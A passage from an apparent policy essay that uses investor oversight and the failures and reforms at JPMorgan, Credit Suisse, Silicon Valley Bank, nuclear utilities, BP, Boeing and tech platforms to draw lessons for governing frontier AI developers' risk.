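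The accounting firm EY examined 80 of the Fortune 100 in 2025 and found that 48% named AI among the risks their boards oversee, up from 16% a year earlier. The share that had assigned AI to at least one board committee rose from 11% to 40%. These figures are based on what companies wrote, so a committee that added two words to its charter would count as much as one that hired its own engineers. Most of the companies use AI but don't train frontier models, so the figures are little help in judging catastrophic risk.

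### Shareholder votes and the SEC

Shareholders who want more than this can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Such proposals are usually advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority. The early ones on AI mostly asked for reports:

| Company | Meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
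| Apple | February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | A new board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Meta | May 2024 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |
| Netflix | June 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 43% |

None of these proposals passed, and none concerned catastrophic risk. The Meta proposal had low overall support, but Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the company's votes. If he cast all of them against the proposal, it received more than 40% of the other votes.

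The SEC has since made it easier to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2025 its staff stopped ruling on most companies' requests to exclude proposals for the coming season. A company could leave a proposal out if it believed it had a reasonable basis, and the shareholder's main recourse was to sue. The next month, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on AI disclosure, including how boards oversee AI. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, preferred to rely on the existing rules.

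The SEC has acted against companies that lie about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025, the agency charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that the app automated purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

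In those cases, investors had paid for technology that didn't exist. The same law could apply to false claims about safety. If the imaginary developer told investors that its controls stop 97.5% of simulated thefts when its own tests showed 95%, investors could have a case, provided the difference was material to the share price. If the developer disclosed the 95% and launched anyway, it would not have broken any disclosure rule.

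### Can investors discipline this risk?

The best argument that investors can restrain an AI developer's risk-taking is based on large funds that own small stakes in almost every listed company. Suppose a security shortcut would add $200 million to the developer's value but cause $500 million of expected damage to other listed companies. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company would gain $2 million and lose $5 million, so it should oppose the shortcut, while an investor who owns only the developer's shares should support it.

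But the fund loses money only when the damage hits companies in its portfolio. If patients, public hospitals and small family businesses bore the same $500 million of damage instead, the fund would gain $2 million. Its managers would also have to discover the shortcut, which the developer might describe in its annual report as "evolving security practices".

Extinction is even harder for a market to price. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirized the problem with mock risk factors written before Anthropic filed. A trader who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone gains nothing by selling Anthropic's shares, because the cash would be worthless too if everyone died. The share price could therefore stay high even if every trader agreed with Amodei's estimate.

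Anthropic's history before the listing fits this pessimism. The ratings group SaferAI cut its score for Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some measurable thresholds with looser ones, and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, the month it dropped its commitment to pause, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog essay that compares the company's valuation with its safety commitments, Anthropic's value has risen by more than $900 billion since the first downgrade. Revenue was also growing rapidly, so investors may not have been rewarding the weaker commitments, but they clearly weren't punishing the company much for them.

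Investors can still limit a developer's funding. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investor interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Safety incidents or ordinary doubts about the price may have contributed. Less funding could also push a company to launch sooner.

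Voting gives other shareholders less influence where founders hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so a proposal they opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. Microsoft has no controlling owner, so its shareholders could pass a safety proposal, but only if a majority preferred a safer model to an earlier release.

Anthropic's prospectus may be more useful to people who don't own shares than to those who do. Someone injured by a cyberattack could quote its warnings to show that the company knew of the danger, and a regulator could ask what the company did about each one. Chakravorti found that the prospectus also warns that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". This gives the company's lawyers a reason to make future statements less informative.

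## How banks with three lines still failed

Investors and regulators do not normally see how people in the three lines treat one another from week to week. But when a bank loses billions, investigators read its emails and interview its staff. At JPMorgan in 2012, Credit Suisse in 2021 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, they found that someone inside had measured the danger well before the loss or collapse.

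### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. One of its London desks traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The desk was originally meant to make money when a weak economy caused losses in the rest of the bank. In the first three months of 2012, it tripled its positions from $51 billion to $157 billion. Other traders nicknamed one of its members, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the trades from emails and recorded phone calls.

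The traders on the desk, in the first line, knew early that they were in trouble. Iksil warned a superior in January about the size of the positions. The traders then started valuing the positions more favourably than the usual midpoint between buying and selling prices, which hid about $432 million of losses by mid-March.

The second line's main measure was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on its worst days. JPMorgan used a 95% level, so with a VaR of $100 million it could expect to lose more than that on about one day in 20, but the figure did not show how much more. In January the investment office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Chief executive Jamie Dimon approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its own VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million,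 although it had not reduced its positions.

An analyst who worked with the traders had built the new model. The bank's internal task force later found that the model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied figures between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

Other measures still showed the danger. The investment office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. A separate model projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it lost, but the office's senior market risk officer dismissed the result as "garbage". The office had appointed its first chief risk officer only that January.

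Internal auditors, the third line, criticised the desk's risk and valuation practices in a report on 30 March, a week after the head of the investment office had ordered the traders to stop trading. The bank's regulator, the OCC, already had concerns about internal audit in the office. Treasury OIG's *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* concludes that a stronger, timelier response by the OCC might have limited the losses.

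JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation as poor. The magazine CFO reports that the task force blamed the office for not escalating the problem to senior management and the board, and thought Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". That criticism is fair but incomplete. Dimon had personally approved the higher VaR limit in January, so at least one warning did reach him, as a request to raise the limit.

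### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, whose earlier hedge fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. It bet on shares through swaps with Credit Suisse. The bank paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. If Archegos couldn't pay, the bank would have to sell the shares it held against the swaps, probably at falling prices, so it took a deposit, called initial margin, as protection.

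According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of directors, the bank cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5% in 2019, after Archegos asked for better terms. The margin was also static, so its dollar amount stayed the same for the life of the swap. If Archegos put down $7.5 million on $100 million of shares and the price doubled, the bank still had only $7.5 million against $200 million, or less than 4%. Dynamic margin, which rises with the risk, would have prevented this, and the bank already used it for Archegos's ordinary share purchases.

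Prime Services, the business that dealt with Archegos, had its own first-line risk unit, which set the margins. When the unit's head died in February 2020, the bank replaced him with a sales executive who had looked after Archegos for years. Experienced staff left, less experienced people replaced them, and each analyst had more and more clients.

The credit risk team, in the second line, set two limits for Archegos. The first was $20 million on potential exposure, a statistical estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. By August 2020 the estimate was almost $530 million. Both risk teams had stopped trusting it after its method changed that January, which partly excuses the breach. The second limit was $250 million on the estimated loss in a market crash, and in July that estimate reached $828 million.

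The business then argued that the bank should test Archegos against a "Bad Week" instead of a "Severe Equity Crash". The risk team agreed, but Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit. Around the same time, the credit analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the first line's risk unit was understaffed and that the people he trusted to "have a backbone" had left. The supervisor agreed. When they raised it with the unit, its staff said things were improving.

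According to the UK PRA's final notice, staff in the US negotiated and monitored the swaps, but the bank booked them in its British companies, so another set of limits applied. The bank made an exception to these limits too. The credit risk team twice supported a temporary increase in one British company's limit, partly because a sudden demand for margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". A senior risk officer in Britain approved the increase without comment.

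The third line had recently seen a similar failure. Another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted in March 2020 and cost Credit Suisse $214 million, about 31 times the revenue it had ever brought in. Internal auditors reviewed the loss for root causes. Like Archegos, Malachite had paid static margin and gone far over its limits, and the same credit analyst covered both funds. The bank then searched for similar clients in the department that had dealt with Malachite and found none, but Archegos was a client of a neighboring department.

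The Malachite review led to a new committee to examine risky clients, co-chaired by the investment bank's CRO. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting in September 2020, set no deadline for ending the breaches, and didn't discuss Archegos again for almost six months. In the meantime, the credit risk team lowered Archegos's rating, more than doubled its potential exposure limit and doubled its crash limit.

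By February 2021, engineers had calculated that applying the rules for Archegos's ordinary share purchases to its swaps would require another $3 billion of margin. Paul, Weiss found no evidence that the head of the first line's risk unit passed this figure to the second line. He asked for less strict rules, which lowered the figure to about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal. On 8 March the committee decided to move Archegos to dynamic margin within a couple of weeks, or else ask it for $250 million.

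Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion of spare margin, with approval from both the first and second lines. Archegos defaulted on 26 March, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of 24 March.

The extra $3 billion would have covered more than half the loss. Archegos might have refused and taken its business to another bank, as Prime Services staff feared, but Credit Suisse would then have avoided even more of the loss.

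### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a much simpler problem. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021 as technology companies deposited money with it. It put much of the money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose quickly in 2022, those bonds lost value because new ones paid more. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

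The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank, concluded that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. The bank had intermittently exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 its managers responded by changing an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money there.

Rough, invented figures show why this helped. Suppose a bank's bonds lose 6% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits that stay become more valuable to the bank because it can keep paying the old low rate on them. If the bank assumes they will stay for two years, that benefit is worth about 2%, and the net loss is 4%. If it assumes five years, the net loss is only 1%, even though the bonds are the same. Silicon Valley Bank had little support for its new assumption, and it also removed hedges against rising rates.

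The second line had no CRO for eight months from April 2022, while the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by about four percentage points. The third line was weak too. In May 2022, supervisors formally criticised internal audit, risk management and the board's oversight. The board didn't get adequate information from managers and didn't hold them to account. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

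The bank's supervisors, whom Arndorfer and Minto would call a fourth line, were also slow to act. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had begun preparing an enforcement agreement the previous summer but hadn't finished it.

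### How the same failures recurred

At all three banks, business carried on while people discussed a crossed limit. Credit Suisse let Archegos add $1.48 billion of net bets on rising shares in the last two weeks before its default. A limit works better if crossing it automatically triggers a consequence, such as a ban on new trades until the exposure is back under the limit. This would shift the burden of persuasion from the risk team to the business, which would have to argue for lifting the ban.

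Each bank also changed how it measured risk when the old measure became inconvenient, and the people involved could give respectable reasons. JPMorgan's staff thought the old VaR model overstated the risk, Prime Services pointed out that Archegos held shares in large companies that normally trade easily, and Silicon Valley Bank had a study of its deposits. Banks do have to correct bad models, but in all three cases the change made the risk look smaller without reducing it. An AI developer could do the same by replacing its hardest simulated thefts with easier ones, probably with a sound technical argument for each replacement. Running the old and new measures side by side for six months would make the effect of such a change much easier to see.

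Risk staff lacked standing in different ways. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer (CRO). At Credit Suisse, the junior risk staff were right, but their seniors adopted the business's arguments, which resembles the cultural capture Kwak described among regulators. The group's CRO didn't know there was anything to report, so a direct line to the board would not have helped.

People also relied on checks that others were supposed to make. The swap traders at Credit Suisse disclaimed responsibility for credit risk and left it to their risk unit. The second line was reassured by the bank's contractual right to demand more margin on short notice, but only the business could use that right, and it didn't intend to because it was afraid of losing the client.

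The losses at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse fell mainly on the banks' own shareholders. The three lines failed even at protecting the firm's own money, the task they suit best, which makes these cases more worrying for AI. An AI developer would need its three lines to hold back a profitable launch to protect people outside the company, and it would have less reason to make them work.

### Bad design or bad use

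Paul, Weiss concluded that people at Credit Suisse had failed to act on what the bank's "architecture of risk controls and processes" showed them, and that the architecture itself was not lacking. Failures of people and failures of structure need different remedies. A company can redesign a reporting line in a month, but changing the organisation chart won't give it risk managers who stand firm under pressure.

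| Bank | Weakness in the design | Failure to use what existed |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | No limits specific to the credit desk's portfolio | Managers tolerated hundreds of breaches and dismissed the $6.3 billion projection |
| Credit Suisse | Risk committees saw data four to six weeks old, and breaches had no deadline | The business didn't use its right to demand margin, and the risk team accepted a milder test |
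| Silicon Valley Bank | Executives' pay took no account of risk | The bank left the CRO's post empty and changed an assumption instead of its bonds |

Paul, Weiss is right that more measurement would not have saved Credit Suisse, because its staff already had ample evidence. But a procedure that allows a client to stay over its limit for most of a year is badly designed, however good its calculations are. When competent people at different banks make the same mistake, it is reasonable to suspect that the structure requires more courage than most employees have. Paul, Weiss itself recommended strict enforcement of limits, and the bank had already set deadlines for ending breaches.

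### What three failures cannot establish

Most of these accounts come from people who had something at stake. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noticed that the task force's views on Dimon were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". Credit Suisse's directors commissioned a report from the law firm Paul, Weiss, which found that nobody had told them of the warnings. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a Risk.net commentary, points out that US rules required a board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on the swap business's risks, and that Paul, Weiss didn't mention them. The bank's chief financial officer also ran the British companies that held the swaps. If he reviewed those reports, the warnings may have gone higher than the directors' report suggests.

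In its review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve faulted its own examiners but also blamed the loosening of rules for mid-sized banks after 2018. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the point about looser rules and puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate rises. Both explanations can be partly true, because higher rates caused the losses but most other banks survived the same rates.

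Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators knew which client had defaulted and could trace that client through ten million documents. A risk manager in 2020 had a list of clients over their limits, most of whom presumably went on to pay.

The larger problem is that nobody writes a report about a loss that was prevented. Suppose dangerous positions build up at 30 banks and the three lines prevent disaster at 27. The public reads about three disasters, as it would if dangerous positions had built up at only three banks and the lines had stopped none of them. The cases alone therefore can't show whether the structure works 90% of the time or never.

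These cases also include no bank without the three lines, since regulators expect every large bank to have something like them. The closest comparison is among the other banks that dealt with Archegos. Nomura lost almost $3 billion in the same collapse, while Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank reported no significant loss. All of them had risk functions and internal auditors, so the difference probably came from how much margin they held and how quickly they sold. But one client's default is far too little evidence to be sure.

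## What changed after accidents and platform scandals

After a serious accident or scandal, companies often rebuild the structures that failed, and their later records provide a rough test of the new structures. Nuclear power, oil and aviation resemble frontier AI more than banking does in one respect, because their worst failures kill people.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after operators misread the signs of a stuck valve. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the Pennsylvania operators hadn't been told the lesson from it. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict government standards and also told the industry to set and enforce its own.

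That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose directors are mostly utility chief executives. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked three decades later. About 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were industry staff on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more reviewing their findings.

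Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of plants had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO hadn't given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, could see them and charged the best plants less. No utility had tried to leave INPO. One that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

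The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed up INPO's oversight with its own inspections and the power to close a plant. INPO kept its grades confidential but told the NRC about serious problems. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), if a utility fails to report a defect as the law requires, INPO must make sure the NRC is told.

INPO's authority took years to build. CSIS notes that some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and that a review by senior executives made it stronger. The decisive case was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where INPO began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO could help remove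 a utility's leaders, but only after more than three years and with a regulator's order.

Plant performance later improved substantially. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median plant produced more than 91% and most had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. INPO was describing its own success, but output and emergency shutdowns are hard to misreport because outsiders can see them.

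It is much harder to establish how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules in the same period, and utilities gained decades of experience with the same reactors. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives the utilities most of the credit. The utilities also had a strong commercial motive. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant that raises its output from 63% to 91% of the maximum earns almost $100 million more a year. A plant that rarely breaks down is safer and more profitable, but an AI developer usually loses money by delaying a model for more testing.

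INPO's confidentiality also has a drawback, because people who live near a plant can't see its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Even so, TerraPower joined in July 2026, becoming the first advanced reactor company to do so, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

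### BP from Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. Investigators found that BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. In 2002 the company had considered removing the 1950s-era equipment that later caused the blast, but kept it partly to save money.

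The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker, found that BP had mistakenly taken falling injury rates as evidence that its refineries were safe (Izundu, Oil & Gas Journal). Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as slips and sprains, so they can fall even as corroding pipes make an explosion more likely. Preventing explosions depends on process safety, which includes equipment design, maintenance and hazard analysis.

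BP had already had three dangerous accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, and its chief executive had told staff that the company would learn from them. The Baker panel concluded that BP had missed that opportunity. CBS News reported that one of the panel's ten recommendations was for an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for five years. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

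In his report on 2009, the monitor found that BP's US refineries had met nearly all of that year's milestones on schedule, though much work remained. BP said in its review of 2009 that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and causing the largest oil spill in US waters.

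The Baker panel had examined five refineries, so the milestones did not cover how BP designed wells. On the rig, BP and its contractors Transocean and Halliburton made several decisions that saved time and money without understanding how the risks combined. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, but Halliburton managers let the job continue.

In September 2010, BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a separate Safety and Operational Risk function. It had its own experts inside the operating units, audited the units' work and could intervene in any of BP's technical activities. In the three lines model, it was a second-line function with the power to stop work by the operating units, which were the first line.

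By BP's count, its most serious process safety events fell from 74 in 2010 to 16 in 2018. But BP also sold many facilities in those years, including Texas City, and a criminal plea agreement with the US government required an outside safety monitor. Either could explain part of the decline. A fire at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, still killed two workers in September 2022.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX

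A congressional investigation of the 2018 and 2019 Boeing crashes blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by the company's managers, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing pays more than 1,000 people to do this work on the FAA's behalf.

Besides creating the board's safety committee in 2019, Boeing set up a product safety organisation, made all its engineers report to the chief engineer, and opened an online channel for staff to report concerns. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. It also separated its employees who act on the FAA's behalf from the design engineers whose work they check.

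Congress then ordered an independent review. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* reports the panel's finding that Boeing's safety procedures matched international standards, but many employees didn't understand their part in them. The panel also saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. The reorganisation had made it harder for managers to retaliate against employees who act on the FAA's behalf, but managers could still do so through those employees' pay and furlough rankings.

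Boeing's measures of its own progress were weak. It counted how many people had completed safety training but didn't measure what they had learned. Product safety determined about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

The panel was still at work when the door plug came off an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the accident to two days at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 18 September 2023 workers opened the plug to repair some rivets but didn't create the required record, so no inspector knew to check it after somebody closed it the next day. None of the specialists who were supposed to close it were at work that day.

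The inspection depended on the same paperwork as the repair, so one omission caused both controls to fail. The imaginary developer's release gate had a similar weakness, because updates that the product team called minor never reached the risk team. The frequency of Boeing's safety committee meetings helped the directors defeat a shareholder lawsuit, but more meetings would not have revealed a job that nobody had recorded.

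The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* found that Boeing's voluntary safety management system had been inadequate for two years before the accident and had lacked formal FAA oversight. The board also blamed the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with removed parts, and asked for another independent review of the company's safety culture. The Senate Commerce Committee had already called for a safety management system "with teeth", and in 2024 the FAA made such systems mandatory for manufacturers.

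The FAA also limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. It accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). After an eight-month review, it restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). That is a sign of progress, but two months later Ryan's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (2026) reported a penalty for 737 production and safety violations. The production limit was probably a much stronger incentive than the fine, because delaying one $50 million aircraft holds up about 16 times as much money.

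### Facebook, Uber and Twitter

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion for deceiving users about their control over their data, in breach of an earlier order. The FTC says its new order allows only an independent privacy committee of the board to remove the compliance officers who run the privacy programme. Mark Zuckerberg and those officers must separately certify every quarter that the company is complying, and a false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. An outside assessor reviews the programme.

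The FTC's settlement with Facebook required compliance officers whom the chief executive couldn't fire, a protection that Anthropic's policy doesn't give its Responsible Scaling Officer. Two of the FTC's five commissioners still voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the business model that gave Facebook a reason to collect so much data.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had broken the order. It said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, and of giving some app developers access to data for longer than promised. Meta called the FTC's action a political stunt.

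Much of the conduct involving children and apps predated April 2020, when the order took effect, so it is weak evidence against the new structure. The assessor's findings are more relevant, and they partly support the structure, since an outsider found the gaps and the regulator learned of them. But the assessor couldn't stop anything. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied, which would have made the assessment a condition of release.

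Uber's self-driving unit had hardly any formal structure for managing safety risks when one of its test cars struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car's operator was looking at a phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Uber had recently reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and nobody was responsible for assessing the risk that a lone operator would get bored and stop paying attention.

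*Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (IndustryWeek, 2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman as calling the operator's behaviour a symptom of a deeper problem with Uber's safety culture. Uber put a second person back in the cars and set up a safety management system. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that the company later promised to publish more safety information. Uber sold the unit in December 2020, before anyone could judge the reforms. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

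Since 2011, an FTC order had required Twitter to have a comprehensive security programme and outside audits. In July 2022 its former head of security, Peiter Zatko, alleged in a complaint that the company had never built an adequate programme. According to CNN's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*, he said that engineers developed and tested software in the live system, with access to customers' data. PBS reported his allegation that Twitter had knowingly let the Indian government place agents on its payroll.

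Zatko also said he had tried to warn the board's risk committee in January 2022 that executives were ignoring security flaws, and that the chief executive fired him two weeks later. According to NPR's *A former employee accuses Twitter of big security lapses* (2022), Twitter replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his complaint was full of inaccuracies. Twitter also pointed to the audits it had filed with the FTC. Those audits don't settle the dispute, because an auditor can truthfully confirm that a security programme exists while engineers bypass it. McNamara's *Twitter Whistleblower Exposes FTC’s Ineffective Efforts to Protect User Data* treats the case as a reason to doubt that the FTC can monitor compliance with its orders.

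Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. Within about two weeks its heads of security, privacy and compliance had all resigned, although the FTC's requirements were still in force.

### What went with lasting improvement

| Case | New structure | Outside pressure | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, 1979 | Peer inspections, with grades shared among chief executives | A regulator that can close plants, and an insurer that sees the grades | Large gains over decades |
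| BP, 2007 | A process safety plan and a monitor for its refineries | Investigators who could only recommend | Deepwater Horizon three years later |
| BP, 2010 | A safety function that can intervene | Prosecutors and an outside monitor | Fewer serious events, but two deaths in 2022 |
| Boeing, 2019 | A board safety committee, then a chief safety officer | A regulator that relied partly on Boeing's employees | The door plug accident in 2024 |
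| Facebook, 2019 | A privacy committee, protected officers and certifications | An assessor and the FTC | Alleged breaches in 2023 |
| Uber, 2018 | A safety management system and a second person in each car | Investigators who could only recommend | Too short to judge |
| Twitter, 2011 | A security programme with outside audits | The FTC | A whistleblower's complaint in 2022 |

Boeing, Facebook and Twitter all had regulators, so having one clearly isn't enough to prevent accidents and scandals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was in a stronger position because it could close a plant before an accident and experts at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations told it where to look. The Federal Trade Commission mostly received paperwork and acted years later.

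Offshore drilling gives the best evidence for outside rules. From 2004 to 2009, workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. British regulators required a "safety case", in which the operator shows in advance how it will control hazards. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, had resisted a comparable requirement in the US for years. Working conditions and reporting may also differ between the regions, but a company has the same board and risk committee in both, so they can't explain the gap.

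The same chapter describes the poor record of self-policing without a regulator. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam holding the ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. The White House accord also relies on voluntary promises, though the EU and several states enforce other rules on AI companies.

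The strongest case for stop authority comes from the US Navy. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme, which splits power three ways. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A safety authority enforces the rules. Before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years. By 2011 it had not lost one that SUBSAFE had certified. Stop authority came with better welding, training and audits, so it can't be credited with all of the improvement.

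A right to stop work helps only if people are willing to use it. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) avoid part of this problem because the inspectors work for other utilities, so the chief executive of the utility being inspected can't fire them.

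Peer pressure might be harder to create among AI developers. Nuclear plants had fixed sites and a small number of designs, and most utilities didn't compete for the same customers. Oil companies worried that inspectors from rivals would learn their trade secrets and that cooperation would break antitrust law. AI developers have the same worries, and a list of which companies' controls stop the fewest simulated thefts would be very useful to a thief. However, INPO reports that utilities kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors. INPO doesn't lobby, so regulators can trust it more easily. The spill commission therefore wanted any similar body for oil to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute in 2011.

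Several reforms failed because they were aimed at the previous accident. BP's monitor watched refineries, but the next disaster was at a well. After a design failure, Boeing reorganised its engineers, but the next failure was on the factory floor. An AI developer that responds to the Hugging Face attack only by securing its test environments could make the same mistake. INPO's inspections cover training, maintenance and management as well as equipment, so they are better suited to finding problems before they cause an accident.

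Chance also complicates every comparison in the table. A company that has a major accident once every ten years on average has about a 60% chance of getting through the next five without one, even if it changes nothing. A few quiet years after a reform are therefore weak evidence that it worked. Measures of frequent events, such as INPO's count of emergency shutdowns, are more informative if they track the risk of the disaster the company is trying to prevent. BP's injury rates were frequent and accurate but did not track that risk.

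Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, attributes INPO's success mainly to shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a damaging accident at one plant can require the owners of all other plants to help pay compensation, which Devanney calls a "suicide pact". The incentive is real, but in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was little compared with the cost of a plant. The utilities had more to fear from losing their own insurance, or from the public and the government turning against nuclear power altogether.

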